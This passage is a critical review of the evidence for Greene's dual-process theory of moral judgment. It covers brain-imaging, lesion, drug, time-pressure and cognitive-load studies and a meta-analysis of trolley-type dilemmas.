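The most important comparison was between answers to difficult personal dilemmas. The DLPFC was more active when people accepted the harm for the greater good than when they rejected it. The 2001 study had compared only kinds of story, so it could not connect a brain region with a verdict. Comparing different answers to the same kind of story is much closer to what the theory is about. The result also doesn't depend on whether "personal" is a good label, as Greene pointed out in his reply to McGuire.

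The posterior cingulate, one of the regions the 2001 study had linked to emotion, was more active when people gave utilitarian answers than when they gave other answers. Greene and his colleagues acknowledged that this challenged the "overly simple view" that utilitarian judgments come entirely from cognition and other judgments entirely from emotion.

Greene later proposed that the two kinds of judgment involve different kinds of emotion. The feeling against pushing works like an alarm, which only signals a person to stop. The concern for five lives works like a currency, and a person can weigh it against other concerns. Berker objects that Greene supports this contrast only with his report of how the cases feel to him. Berker does not think the posterior cingulate result refutes the theory, but he thinks Greene should leave open what the region does.

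In *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025), the psychologists Philip Quinlan and Dale Cohen, who are highly critical of the theory, trace how the proposed location of the reasoning process also changed. The 2004 study emphasised the front part of the DLPFC. Researchers then found that patients whose damage reached this part gave more utilitarian answers, though the theory might have suggested they would give fewer. Greene replied that these patients had lost the emotional response, so they had nothing to override, and that another part of the DLPFC could still do the reasoning. This is possible, but he needed independent evidence that the two parts do different jobs, and Quinlan and Cohen note that the sources he gave for it were unpublished.

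### Three questions about the same dilemma

Shenhav and Greene (2014), in *Integrative Moral Judgment*, tested Greene's view that the amygdala produces the emotional alarm and the VMPFC combines it with other considerations. Earlier work had left unclear whether the VMPFC produced the alarm, combined it with those considerations, or did both.

They scanned 39 people, 35 of whom they could analyse, while these people read 48 dilemmas in which saving the most lives required harming somebody. After each dilemma the participants answered one of three questions about the two options:

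- Which do you think will produce better results?
- Which do you feel worse about doing?
- Which do you find more morally acceptable?

The question appeared only on the last screen, so participants read every story without knowing what they would judge. This let the researchers compare brain activity for different questions about the same kind of story. They also adjusted the scanner to reduce signal loss in the area that the 2001 study had failed to image.

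Participants agreed that the utilitarian option would produce better results, but they were divided over which option felt worse and which was more acceptable. Shenhav and Greene predicted each person's rating of moral acceptability in a dilemma from the other participants' average ratings of the results and of how the options felt. All ratings ran from −1.5 to 1.5. The utilitarian option's acceptability rating rose by 0.60 for each point by which others rated its results as better, and fell by 0.30 for each point by which they rated it as feeling worse.

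So both considerations counted, as the theory predicts, but they were not fully separate. Options that felt worse also tended to get lower ratings for their results (a correlation of −0.42), so a person's feelings may influence what she thinks will happen, or the other way round.

The amygdala was more active when the utilitarian action felt worse and when people disapproved of it overall. The VMPFC was more active when people judged what was morally acceptable than when they judged only the results or only how the options felt. Activity in the two regions was most strongly correlated when people judged how the options felt, and least strongly when they judged the results. Shenhav and Greene concluded that the two regions have the different roles they had proposed.

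This is better evidence than the 2001 contrast because Shenhav and Greene asked people how the actions felt, so they didn't have to assume that the stories differed in emotion. Difficulty doesn't easily explain the VMPFC result. People took longer to answer the moral question (4.5 seconds) than the question about results (4.1 seconds), but less time than the question about feelings (5.1 seconds), and the analysis allowed for response times. The study still can't show that the amygdala caused anyone to disapprove. The order of the response times is a little surprising for a theory that once described emotion as the fast process, though having a feeling may be quick even if comparing two feelings takes time.

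### Reading a process off an active region

Most of the imaging evidence depends on reverse inference. A researcher sees that a region is active, recalls that it was active in earlier studies of emotion, and concludes that the person in the scanner is having an emotional response. This inference is weak if the region is also active during many other tasks.

The size of the problem is easy to calculate. Let *E* mean that a task involves emotion and *A* that the region is active. By Bayes' theorem,

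P(*E* | *A*) = P(*A* | *E*) P(*E*) / [P(*A* | *E*) P(*E*) + P(*A* | not *E*) P(not *E*)].

Suppose a researcher thinks a dilemma is as likely to involve emotion as not, and a brain region is active in 80 percent of emotional tasks. If the region is active in only 10 percent of other tasks, seeing it active raises the probability of emotion from 50 to 89 percent. If it is active in 60 percent of other tasks, the probability rises only to 57 percent. Predicting the activity beforehand, as Greene and his colleagues did for emotion in 2001 and for the DLPFC in 2004, prevents a researcher from inventing an explanation afterwards, but it doesn't make the region any less likely to be active in other kinds of task.

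The philosopher Colin Klein applied this objection to Greene's work, arguing that the regions in question take part in many different processes, which makes the imaging data "an extremely weak test" of the theory. Greene had already acknowledged part of the problem in *How (and where) does moral judgment work?* (2002), where he and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt concluded that many brain areas contribute to moral judgment and none is devoted to it.

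Greene's 2001 study found more activity for personal dilemmas in the medial frontal cortex, the posterior cingulate and nearby areas at the side of the brain. Neuroscientists now discuss these regions as parts of the default mode network, which is most active when people are resting or letting their minds wander. Quinlan and Cohen cite evidence that the network is also active when people hold information in working memory, and that its activity depends on how much detail they have in mind, not on the emotional tone. A story about pushing a stranger off a bridge may be easier to picture in detail than one about voting for a policy. The personal dilemmas all had particular people as victims, so this difference in detail is a serious alternative to the emotional explanation.

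The ACC result also has another possible explanation, since the region may detect errors as well as monitor conflict. Greene and his colleagues thought this alternative was of little use because there are no errors in a moral dilemma. Quinlan and Cohen reply that a person trying to work out the best outcome can make mistakes and may check for them, so the ACC might be active even if only one process were at work.

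They also argue that the theory's supporters can explain almost any pattern of activity after the fact. Their examples include the posterior cingulate result and a later scanning study in which the orbitofrontal cortex, not the DLPFC, was more active in people who leaned towards utilitarian answers. They conclude that the imaging support "appears invalid" and make a separate argument about what researchers assume when they label an answer utilitarian.

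The criticism is strong against the early studies, but its conclusion goes too far. In 2014, Shenhav and Greene compared the amygdala's activity with people's own reports of how an action felt, so the link to feeling did not rest only on earlier studies of other tasks. Researchers can also test a region's role by changing its activity. *tDCS Over DLPFC Leads to Less Utilitarian Response in Moral-Personal Judgment* (2018) reported that people gave fewer utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas when a weak current was passed through the scalp over the DLPFC. This suggests that the region contributes to those answers. But the current ran in opposite directions on the two sides of the head, so it is hard to say how it affected the region as a whole.

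### Slow answers and brain waves

Newer work is hard to interpret for the same reason. Vergara-Morales, Matamala and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Decision-Making in Chilean University Students*, recorded the brain activity of 32 psychology students with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical signals at the scalp. EEG tracks changes in activity much faster than a scanner but is much worse at locating them, particularly with only the eight electrodes used in this study. The students judged twelve ethical problems from a psychologist's working life, half of them personal and half impersonal.

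Participants took longer over the impersonal problems. Slower decisions came with higher activity at the front of the head and lower activity further back. The researchers suggest that impersonal problems require more deliberation because they involve abstract professional norms. In the 2018 stimulation study, answers to impersonal dilemmas also took longer, at 8.4 seconds compared with 7.1 for personal ones.

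Greene had expected the delay when people approve of personal harm. The new results don't contradict that prediction, because they compare kinds of dilemma, not approvals with rejections. But the theory can explain slow answers to personal dilemmas by conflict and slow answers to impersonal ones by deliberation, so neither result supports it much. Vergara-Morales and colleagues recognise this, and use the dual-process theory as a guide to interpretation without assuming that there are two separate systems. They also describe models in which evidence for each option accumulates in a single process until there is enough for a decision. In these models, close decisions take longer because the evidence builds up slowly.

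### Intuitive or deontological?

Even if brain regions could be matched to mental processes with complete reliability, scans of people judging the footbridge case would be hard to interpret. Pushing the man is both the utilitarian answer and the counterintuitive one, since most people immediately feel that it is wrong. If brain activity differs when people approve of pushing him, that could be because they are counting lives or because they are going against an intuition.

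Guy Kahane and colleagues (2012) ran another scanning study to separate the effect of an answer's intuitiveness from that of the moral theory it fitted. They added dilemmas in which the utilitarian answer is the intuitive one, such as whether to tell a white lie to prevent a greater harm. In that case, insisting on the rule against lying is the counterintuitive answer. Counterintuitive answers were harder to give and were associated with more activity in part of the anterior cingulate cortex, whether they were utilitarian or deontological. Differences in brain activity depended mostly on whether an answer was intuitive and much less on which moral theory it fitted.

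Greene's theory can accommodate some of this. He accepts that intuition favours the greater good in cases like the drowning child, and Kahane's results are compatible with a conflict between an intuition and whatever overrides it. But they are evidence against pairing deontological judgments in general with one set of brain regions and utilitarian judgments with another. If so, the DLPFC activity that Greene and his colleagues found in 2004 may have come from the effort of resisting a strong intuition, and people might need the same effort to refuse a harmless lie on principle.

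## Patients with brain damage and people given drugs

Brain scans don't show whether an emotional response makes people reject the push or merely follows the rejection, because the scanner would record much the same activity in either case. Researchers can separate these possibilities by testing people whose emotional responses are weak for reasons other than their moral judgments. If the feeling comes after the judgment, these people should answer as everyone else does. If it helps to produce the judgment, they should approve of the push more often but judge the switch normally, as Greene predicted after reading Damasio.

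Brain damage and drugs can each weaken or strengthen feelings. Damage is often confined to one part of the brain, but researchers can't assign injuries at random, so patients may differ from other people in ways besides the damage. Researchers can give the same person a drug one day and a placebo another, but the drug acts on much of the brain at once.

### Dementia

Mario Mendez and colleagues (2005) studied frontotemporal dementia, a disease that destroys tissue in the frontal and temporal lobes and often makes people indifferent to others' feelings. They presented the switch and footbridge cases to 26 patients with the disease, 26 with Alzheimer's disease and 26 healthy people. At least 80 percent of each group said they would turn the trolley. Nearly 60 percent of the patients with frontotemporal dementia said they would push the man, compared with about 20 percent of each of the other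 groups.

The Alzheimer's group makes this a good design because those patients also had dementia, so general mental decline doesn't explain the difference. The answers about the switch suggest that all three groups could follow a story of this kind.

The disease affects several brain regions, so the study could not locate the cause precisely. Later work has found the same tendency. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a 2026 review, links it to reduced empathy rather than a general loss of planning and self-control. The review also reports that these patients often mistake accidental harm for intentional harm and judge attempted harm permissible, so they differ from other people in more than their willingness to sacrifice one person to save five.

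### Damage to the VMPFC

For *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues tested six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (VMPFC) on both sides of the brain, four after a burst aneurysm and two after tumour surgery. Their intelligence was largely intact, but a neuropsychologist rated five of them as severely lacking in empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and none of the six had normal skin responses to disturbing pictures.

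The researchers compared them with 12 healthy people and with 12 patients whose damage was outside the regions thought to matter for emotion. Everyone answered 50 questions adapted from Greene's stories, in the form "Would you … in order to …?"

The three groups gave similar answers to the non-moral and impersonal dilemmas. On the personal ones, the VMPFC patients approved more often, and the whole difference came from the 13 stories that divided the other participants, such as one about smothering one's baby to save a number of people. The odds that a VMPFC patient would approve in these cases were 4.7 times those for a healthy person. If a healthy person approved of half of such actions, a patient would approve of 82 percent. In the other eight stories, including one about abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, all six VMPFC patients rejected the action, as did almost everyone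 else.

Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit rules they still knew, one in favour of saving more people and another against harming anyone. This explains why the patients refused to abandon the baby, but not why they would follow the first rule when the two conflict. Explaining that requires assuming, as Greene does, that the rule against harm usually gets much of its force from feeling.

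Elisa Ciaramelli and colleagues (2007) found the same pattern in seven other VMPFC patients, compared with 12 healthy people. The patients accepted personal harms more often but otherwise answered normally. They also accepted these harms more quickly, which fits Greene's idea that they had no alarm to override. According to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, a 2012 review, healthy people with stronger sweat responses to such dilemmas were less likely to approve of harm for the greater good, and VMPFC patients showed no such response before approving.

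### Citalopram and lorazepam

Crockett, Clark and colleagues (2010), in *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*, tried to strengthen the aversion to harm instead. They gave healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that raises levels of the chemical messenger serotonin. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that 24 people took part, and neither they nor the experimenters knew whether they were getting citalopram, a comparison drug or a placebo. Participants were more likely to judge harmful actions forbidden when they took citalopram, but only where the harm was emotionally vivid, as in the footbridge case. The effect was stronger in people who scored high on empathy.

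The drug may not have acted on moral feeling in particular. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (2013) describes a hypothesis that serotonin makes people hold back whenever they expect something unpleasant. The utilitarian answer in these dilemmas is nearly always to act, so a general reluctance to act would look the same as a stronger objection to harming people. In a later experiment, reported in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (2015), Crockett, Siegel and colleagues let people earn money by accepting painful electric shocks to themselves or to a stranger. Citalopram made them more reluctant to accept either.

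Perkins, Leonard and colleagues (2013), in *A Dose of Ruthlessness*, gave 40 healthy volunteers one- and two-milligram doses of lorazepam, which doctors prescribe for anxiety. The larger the dose, the more willing the volunteers were to approve of personal harm, while their answers to impersonal and non-moral dilemmas did not change significantly. Lorazepam is also a sedative, but it slowed answers to all three kinds of dilemma equally, so drowsiness probably does not explain the result.

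Martinez, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm*, repeated the test in Taiwan with 41 volunteers and half a milligram of the drug. Approval of personal harm rose from 33.6 percent on the placebo to 40.3 percent on the drug, while approval of impersonal harm fell from 63.9 to 48.3 percent. The fall was larger than the rise but not quite statistically significant, and Greene's theory does not predict it. Each volunteer judged only five impersonal stories per session, so that measure was noisy. The 6.7-point rise for personal harm should be treated with some caution too.

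In a second experiment with 31 people, lorazepam had more effect on judgments about what "you" may do than on judgments about what somebody else may do. This fits the idea of an alarm that monitors a person's own actions. However, Martinez and colleagues cite research in which propranolol, a heart drug that lowers bodily arousal, made people less willing to give utilitarian answers. If the alarm worked through a racing heart, the drug should have had the opposite effect.

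Some of the same researchers later gave lorazepam to 81 people who watched short animations of someone hurting or helping another person. The drug did not reliably change how much blame or praise participants gave (Martinez, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Acute lorazepam administration does not significantly affect moral attitudes or judgments*). Nobody in the animations had to harm one person to save others, so the result does not contradict the earlier ones, but it suggests that the drug does not make people more lenient about harm in general.

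### Less aversion or more concern?

Lorazepam also made the volunteers in the study by Perkins and colleagues more willing to approve of harming people for selfish reasons. The researchers concluded that anxiety holds people back from harming others whatever the motive. On this reading, the drug increased utilitarian answers by weakening that restraint, not by making people care more about the greater good.

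Greene holds that nearly everyone already thinks five lives are worth more than one, and that this thought decides the answer once the opposing feeling has gone. His theory therefore does not require brain damage or a drug to add any concern for the greater good. The dispute is about what is left when the feeling goes. Suppose again that a person approves when the pull towards saving lives is stronger than the resistance to harming. A healthy person with a pull of 5 and a resistance of 6 says no. A patient with the same pull whose resistance has dropped to 2 says yes, and cares about the five people as much as the healthy person does. A patient with a pull of only 1 and no resistance also says yes, but hardly cares about anybody.

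This second possibility is serious for people who have lost their empathy. *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* (2023) calls it puzzling that these patients seem to favour a moral theory based on concern for everyone's happiness. Healthy people may also reach the same answer in different ways. In *Cold or calculating?*, a 2013 scanning study, counterintuitive utilitarian answers were more common both among people who enjoy effortful thinking and among people with a trait that, like psychopathic traits, involves low empathy and antisocial tendencies.

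Stories in which the harm serves no greater good are a partial test, because someone who merely lacks restraint should approve of the harm in some of them too. Volunteers on lorazepam approved of it more often, and the 2026 review reports that the moral deficits of patients with frontotemporal dementia are especially marked in these stories. The VMPFC patients in Koenigs's study rejected the harm in every one. Lack of restraint is therefore a strong explanation for the lorazepam and dementia results but a weaker one for the VMPFC patients, who distinguished between harm that saves lives and harm that is merely convenient. They could have done that by following learned rules, though, without much concern for the people involved.

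### The dispute over the DLPFC

Moll and de Oliveira-Souza (2007), in *Moral judgments, emotions and the utilitarian brain*, objected to interpreting Koenigs's results as reason prevailing over emotion. They argued, among other things, that some of the patients also had damage to the front part of the DLPFC.

Greene (2007), in *Why are VMPFC Patients More Utilitarian?*, replied that the undamaged part further back could still do the reasoning. Moll and de Oliveira-Souza (2007), in *Response to Greene*, answered that this rear part serves working memory and control in general and has no special role in morality. Greene can accept that, because he doesn't claim that the brain has a system reserved for moral reasoning. The patients' test scores also give his position some support. Five of the six scored normally on the Stroop task and on a card-sorting test of flexible thinking, so most of them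 apparently kept the abilities he attributes to the manual mode.

Their other objection was about the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. VMPFC patients reject unfair offers more often than other people, although someone calmly calculating their gain would take any money offered. *The role of social cognition in decision making*, a 2008 review, concludes that a simple change in emotional responsiveness cannot explain both these rejections and the patients' judgments about moral dilemmas, though it notes that the game involves real money and the dilemmas are imaginary.

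Moll and de Oliveira-Souza propose that the VMPFC and the region in front of it support guilt and compassion, while a region towards the side of the frontal lobes supports anger and indignation. If so, patients with VMPFC damage could still resent a stingy offer but would not feel compassion for the man on the footbridge. Koenigs and colleagues similarly suggest that the patients' emotions are generally blunted but flare up when they are provoked.

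Both explanations include Greene's claim that feelings help cause the usual objection to pushing, but contradict his claim that a separate reasoning process competes with those feelings. Studying more patients with VMPFC damage could not settle this disagreement, because such damage tests only the emotional side of his theory.

### Damage that makes people refuse the switch

Van Honk, Terburg and colleagues (2022) found in *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage* that people with this damage were less willing to sacrifice one person, although Greene's link between the alarm and the amygdala might suggest they would be more willing. They tested five South Africans with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder that had damaged the basolateral part of the amygdala on both sides and spared the rest. Eleven healthy people from the same area, matched for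 age, IQ, income and religion, answered the 50 questions that Koenigs had used, translated into Afrikaans.

All 11 healthy people said they would turn the trolley, but none of the five patients did. In another story, a researcher can save millions by testing a vaccine that will kill one person. All but one of the healthy people approved, and none of the patients did. Across all the stories that involved sacrificing a life, the patients' approval was 61 percentage points lower than the healthy people's. The two groups did not reliably differ on the other moral dilemmas.

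To explain this, van Honk and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on learning. Model-free choice relies on the values that actions have gained through past reward and punishment, while model-based choice relies on predicting the actions' consequences. In rodents, the central part of the amygdala supports model-free choice, and the basolateral part supports model-based choice and restrains the model-free kind. Damage to the basolateral part would therefore weaken concern for the outcome and strengthen aversion to the act. Greene could accept this explanation by placing the alarm in the central part of the amygdala.

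The patients' refusals were as marked for impersonal harm as for personal harm. This is awkward for Greene, who holds that the switch case sets off little or no emotional alarm.

The patients' own reasons also cast doubt on the word "breakdown". They understood that more people would die if they did nothing, but four of the five said they could not act because it was too upsetting or because it "hurts too much". That sounds more like unusually strong resistance than a failure to weigh outcomes. Scientific American's *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity* suggests instead that people with such damage may fall back on a rigid rule such as "never harm anyone", perhaps learned in childhood, so their refusals are as hard to interpret as VMPFC patients' approval of harm.

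McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region essential for memory, approved of sacrificing one person to save others less often than healthy people did, and had stronger skin responses. But van Honk and colleagues cite other studies in which such patients mostly judged normally. They also cite a patient with damage to both the hippocampus and the amygdala who gave more utilitarian answers.

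### How much five or six patients can establish

A small group can show that an effect exists if the effect is large. Five of the 16 people in the South African study refused to turn the trolley, and they were the five patients with brain damage. If the damage made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 4,368. Estimating the size of an effect from so few people is much harder. Even if 45 percent of all people with this damage would turn the trolley, a group of five would all refuse about one time in twenty.

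The calculation also assumes that the two groups were otherwise alike. The patients had a genetic disease, so their brains may have developed differently, whereas Koenigs's patients were injured as adults. Everyone in the South African study belonged to the Dutch Reformed Church and lived in a poor rural area. This shared background cannot explain why the patients differed from their neighbours, but people with the same damage and a different upbringing might rely on a different rule.

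In Koenigs's study, the VMPFC patients approved more often in all 13 of the difficult stories, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the same six people judged each one. It matters more that other teams found the same thing in other patients. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists ten papers in which people with VMPFC damage, other frontal injuries or frontotemporal dementia were more likely to approve of personal harm for the greater good. The finding about the basolateral amygdala is still based on five people.

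The ten papers make it likely that the usual objection to pushing depends on an intact VMPFC, but they don't show what the region contributes. Shenhav and Greene's scans suggested that the VMPFC combines an emotional response from the amygdala with other considerations. The patients' answers can't confirm this, because they would be the same whether the damage had destroyed the source of the feeling or only stopped the feeling from affecting decisions.

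## Experiments with time pressure, distraction and prompts to reflect

Researchers use patients and drugs to study the emotional side of Greene's theory. The theory also claims that people who approve of the push usually reach that judgment by deliberate reasoning. Researchers can test that claim on people without rare injuries by hurrying, distracting or tiring them, or by asking them to stop and think.

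If utilitarian judgments depend on the manual mode, hindering deliberation should make them slower or less common, and encouraging it should make them more common. Judgments against causing the harm should come as quickly as before, because the automatic emotional response is enough to produce them.

The prediction mostly concerns people who are close to the line between approving and refusing. Suppose the resistance to harming is 6 and a distraction reduces the pull towards saving lives by 2. A person with a pull of 7 approves when she can concentrate and refuses when she can't. Someone with a pull of 10 approves either way, and someone with a pull of 3 always refuses. Greene therefore recommends testing the theory only with dilemmas that involve personal harm and divide people, such as the crying baby.

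### Adding a second task

Greene and four colleagues reported the best-known test in *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (2008). Their 82 students read dilemmas that appeared on a screen one character at a time above a stream of digits. In the cognitive-load condition, they also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5.

The cognitive load, watching for the digit 5, slowed utilitarian answers by about three quarters of a second but had no significant effect on the speed of the other answers, according to *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (Zheng, Wang and Tian, 2025). This selectivity is the best feature of the result, because a task that merely made the stories harder to read should have slowed every answer.

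But the load did not change how many utilitarian answers the students gave. Quinlan and Cohen call the result partial support, and note that Greene's team had predicted slower utilitarian answers, fewer of them, or both, so a change in speed alone could count as a success. The students had no time limit, so they may have made up for the distraction by thinking a little longer. If so, load should reduce utilitarian answers when people can't take extra time.

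*Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites two studies in which sleep-deprived people also took longer to give utilitarian answers.

Other researchers did find fewer utilitarian answers under cognitive load. Bastien Trémolière and Jean-François Bonnefon (2014) showed people a pattern of dots, then a dilemma, and asked them to reproduce the pattern after they had answered. When killing one person would save five, people who had to remember a difficult pattern approved of the killing less often than people with an easy one. When it would save 500, the difficulty of the pattern made no difference. Trémolière and Bonnefon thought people could accept killing one to save 500 without much effort.

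Quinlan and Cohen describe another interpretation of these results. Saving 500 people instead of five raised approval only among people who were under a heavy cognitive load or short of time, not among those with attention to spare. If distracted people respond to the difference between five and 500, they must be able to take account of the number of lives without much deliberate thought.

### Eight seconds or three minutes

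In *Time and moral judgment*, Suter and Hertwig (2011) gave 67 psychology students at the University of Basel ten dilemmas and asked whether the proposed action was morally right. One group had at most eight seconds to answer each question, while the other had to wait three minutes before answering.

Three of the dilemmas, including the crying baby, required harming someone as a means to saving others. In these, the hurried students said no 52 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for the students who waited. The delay made no reliable difference in the impersonal dilemmas or in personal ones where the harm was a side effect. Greene's theory predicts this pattern. Only three students missed the deadline, each on one dilemma, so the result doesn't have the problem that undermined the time-pressure experiments on cooperation, where researchers had excluded about half of the hurried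 players.

In a second experiment, Suter and Hertwig told 40 students to answer quickly and intuitively and another 40 to take as much time as they wanted. The first group took about 4.5 seconds on average and answered no to the same three dilemmas 50 percent of the time. The second group took about 12 seconds on average and answered no 32 percent of the time.

Neither experiment stopped people from thinking before the question appeared. Students spent about 27 seconds reading each story, and the time limit began only afterwards. They could have weighed one life against several while reading, so it is a little surprising that the deadline had such a large effect.

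Suter and Hertwig also tested 34 students who spent three minutes on a distracting task and then had to answer intuitively. These students said no 31 percent of the time, the same rate as those who had spent three minutes deliberating. Suter and Hertwig suggest that people can control a gut response by unconscious thought. For Greene, reasoning is conscious, so on his account the distracted students should have answered like the hurried ones. Perhaps the gut response fades after a few minutes, in which case the delay may have mattered more than the reasoning for the students who deliberated.

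### Tricky arithmetic first

Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Greene (2012) tried to encourage deliberation with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs ten cents, but then the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is five cents. A person who has just caught such a mistake may be more likely to question the next answer that comes to mind.

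The experimenters gave some people a test of three maths problems before they judged three moral dilemmas about sacrificing someone to save others, and gave the rest the test afterwards. People who took the test first judged the sacrifices more acceptable. Pereira explains in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)* (2024) that the experiment was also aimed at the social intuitionist model, on which quick emotional responses, not reasoning, produce moral evaluations. If taking the test first can change people's moral judgments, that model leaves out something important.

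The finding failed to replicate in both attempts listed in FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, a page in an online atlas of replications. Florian Cova and colleagues (2018) made one of these attempts as part of a project that repeated 40 studies in experimental philosophy. They used 298 participants, compared with 92 in the original analysis. About 70 percent of the findings tested in the project replicated, so the failure can't easily be blamed on a generally unfavourable method.

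Even if the replication had succeeded, arithmetic problems might have made people more reflective, or they might have put people in the mood to count, which favours saving five. The evidence that arithmetic changes moral judgments is weak in any case. In *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012), Denise and Robert Cummins report that people who had done mental arithmetic approved of smothering the crying baby about as often as a control group, which approved 40 percent of the time. People who had rated pleasant material approved only 20 percent of the time. This second result is also hard to reconcile with Greene's account, since pleasant feelings might be expected to weaken the emotional alarm and raise approval.

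### People who reason well

Researchers can also ask whether people who reason more, or better, give more utilitarian answers, which requires no experimental manipulation. Several early studies found that they do. *Reduced empathic concern* cites research linking utilitarian answers to greater working memory capacity, enjoyment of effortful thinking and higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test.

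These correlations might instead arise because people who like analysing problems feel less distress at the thought of harming someone. Indrajeet Patil and colleagues (2021) addressed this in eight studies that used questionnaires, reasoning tasks and measurements of brain structure. They also used process dissociation, which estimates a person's concern for outcomes separately from their reluctance to harm. People who reasoned better, or preferred to think things through, were more inclined towards utilitarian solutions, but they were no less concerned about harm.

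This is some of the best behavioural evidence for Greene's theory. It fits his claim that reasoning can strengthen the case for the sacrifice without weakening the feeling against it, and it distinguishes good reasoners from people who approve because they lack empathy. But it compares people who differ in many ways, including education, and it doesn't show that anybody reasoned while judging a dilemma. The utilitarian answer might have become automatic for a person who often thinks about costs and benefits, as driving does with practice.

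Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2026), in *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)*, warn that researchers have not consistently replicated the link between reasoning and utilitarian answers. Their counterexamples are mainly experiments that tried to change how much people deliberated. Those results are compatible with Patil's, because a lasting difference between people may not be one that an experimenter can produce in a few minutes.

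### Larger experiments and a pooled estimate

*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), by Gustav Tinghög and colleagues, reports much larger tests. In the first experiment, 543 people answered moral dilemmas under time pressure and 559 had to wait before answering. The hurried group gave utilitarian answers 48.6 percent of the time and the other group 45.3 percent. This difference was small, not statistically significant, and the opposite of what Greene's account predicts. In a second experiment with 311 people, cognitive load slightly reduced utilitarian answers, but again not significantly. An effect as large as the one in Basel would have been hard to miss with more than a thousand people.

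Their dilemmas included impersonal ones, which Greene considers unsuitable for testing the theory. But Alejandro Rosas and David Aguilar-Pardo (2020) used only personal dilemmas. In four online studies with 2,264 people in total, they told some participants to think fast and gave them very little time, and told others to wait and consider the story carefully. They concluded that extreme time pressure reveals utilitarian intuitions.

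The philosopher Paul Rehren (2024) combined 68 experiments from 44 articles, with 14,003 participants, to estimate the overall effect. The experimenters had distracted people, tired them out beforehand, restricted or extended their time, or prompted them to think in a particular way. Rehren scored each result as positive if more deliberation went with more utilitarian judgments.

The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.00 to 0.12, just short of statistical significance. If about half of a group approves of a sacrifice, a yes-or-no answer has a standard deviation of 0.5, so an effect of 0.06 is about three percentage points. The top of the range would be six points, compared with the 21-point difference Suter and Hertwig had found.

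The effect was still small with the dilemmas Greene prefers. It was 0.03 in experiments that used only personal dilemmas and 0.05 in those that used only personal dilemmas that divide people. In a smaller set of 12 studies that used process dissociation, the effect on concern for outcomes was 0.11, with a range from −0.01 to 0.23.

The published experiments probably also exaggerate the effect. Small studies vary a lot by chance, so some should find that deliberation makes people less utilitarian. Rehren found few small published studies with that result, which suggests that researchers or journals left some unpublished. When he filled in the 17 results that seemed to be missing, the estimate fell to −0.02. The unpublished work he did find includes a master's thesis from Greene's university, *Short-Term Retention, Time Pressure, and Accessibility Tasks Do Not Interfere* (2010). In its four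 online experiments, tasks that should have interfered with utilitarian judgments according to the theory did not do so.

A defender of the theory can point out that the effect was 0.11 and statistically significant in experiments where the researchers checked that their manipulation had worked. The defender could add that almost half of the results came from studies without such a check, and that a manipulation that failed can't test the theory. However, the effect in the checked studies was not reliably larger than in the others, and 0.11 is only five or six percentage points.

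Rehren also counted only what people answered, not how long they took, so his analysis doesn't contradict the 2008 finding that cognitive load slows utilitarian answers. It is strong evidence, though, against the idea that people with no time to think will usually fall back on "don't push". If most utilitarian verdicts required the manual mode, disabling it for a few seconds should change far more of them.

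These manipulations may achieve so little partly because deliberation and intuition are not opposite ends of a scale. Cheung and colleagues developed questions about how a person had reached a particular decision, such as how far she trusted her gut feeling and how carefully she weighed the pros and cons. They found that intuition and deliberation varied independently. A prompt to think carefully may therefore leave the gut feeling as strong as it was.

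### Two answers to the same dilemma

Experiments that compare a hurried group with an unhurried one can't show whether any particular person changed her mind. In *The Intuitive Greater Good*, Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) asked each participant to answer the same dilemma twice. Participants first gave the answer that came to mind, with little time and a pattern of dots to remember. They then saw the dilemma again without the memory task and had as long as they wanted to give a final answer.

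If people reach utilitarian verdicts by correcting a first impulse, most of those who end up approving should have refused at first. The shares Quinlan and Cohen report for each combination of first and final answers imply that about 5 percent of people started utilitarian and then changed.

| First answer | Final answer utilitarian | Final answer deontological |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | about 74% | about 5% |
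| Deontological | about 11% | about 10% |

Of the final utilitarian answers, 87.5 percent had been utilitarian from the start, and the rest came from people who had first refused.

The table also gives some support to Greene. People who began by refusing changed their minds about half the time, while people who began by approving rarely did. Deliberation therefore raised the share of utilitarian answers from about 79 percent to about 85. But this shift is modest, and deliberation can't be the usual route to a utilitarian answer if most people who give one had already reached it under pressure.

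One might object that the first answers were not purely intuitive, since a determined participant can compare five with one in a second or two, even while remembering some dots. But if the manual mode is that quick and that hard to disturb, load and time pressure are not useful tests of it, and the earlier studies that used them to support the theory would no longer support it.

Białek and De Neys (2017) report in *Dual processes and moral conflict* that people who refuse the sacrifice still notice the lives it would save, even under cognitive load. Zheng and colleagues add that load in these experiments made people less likely to choose the sacrifice but did not reduce their sensitivity to the conflict. This matches Greene's view that everyone thinks of saving more lives, but it fits less well with the idea that the thought arrives only after some effort.

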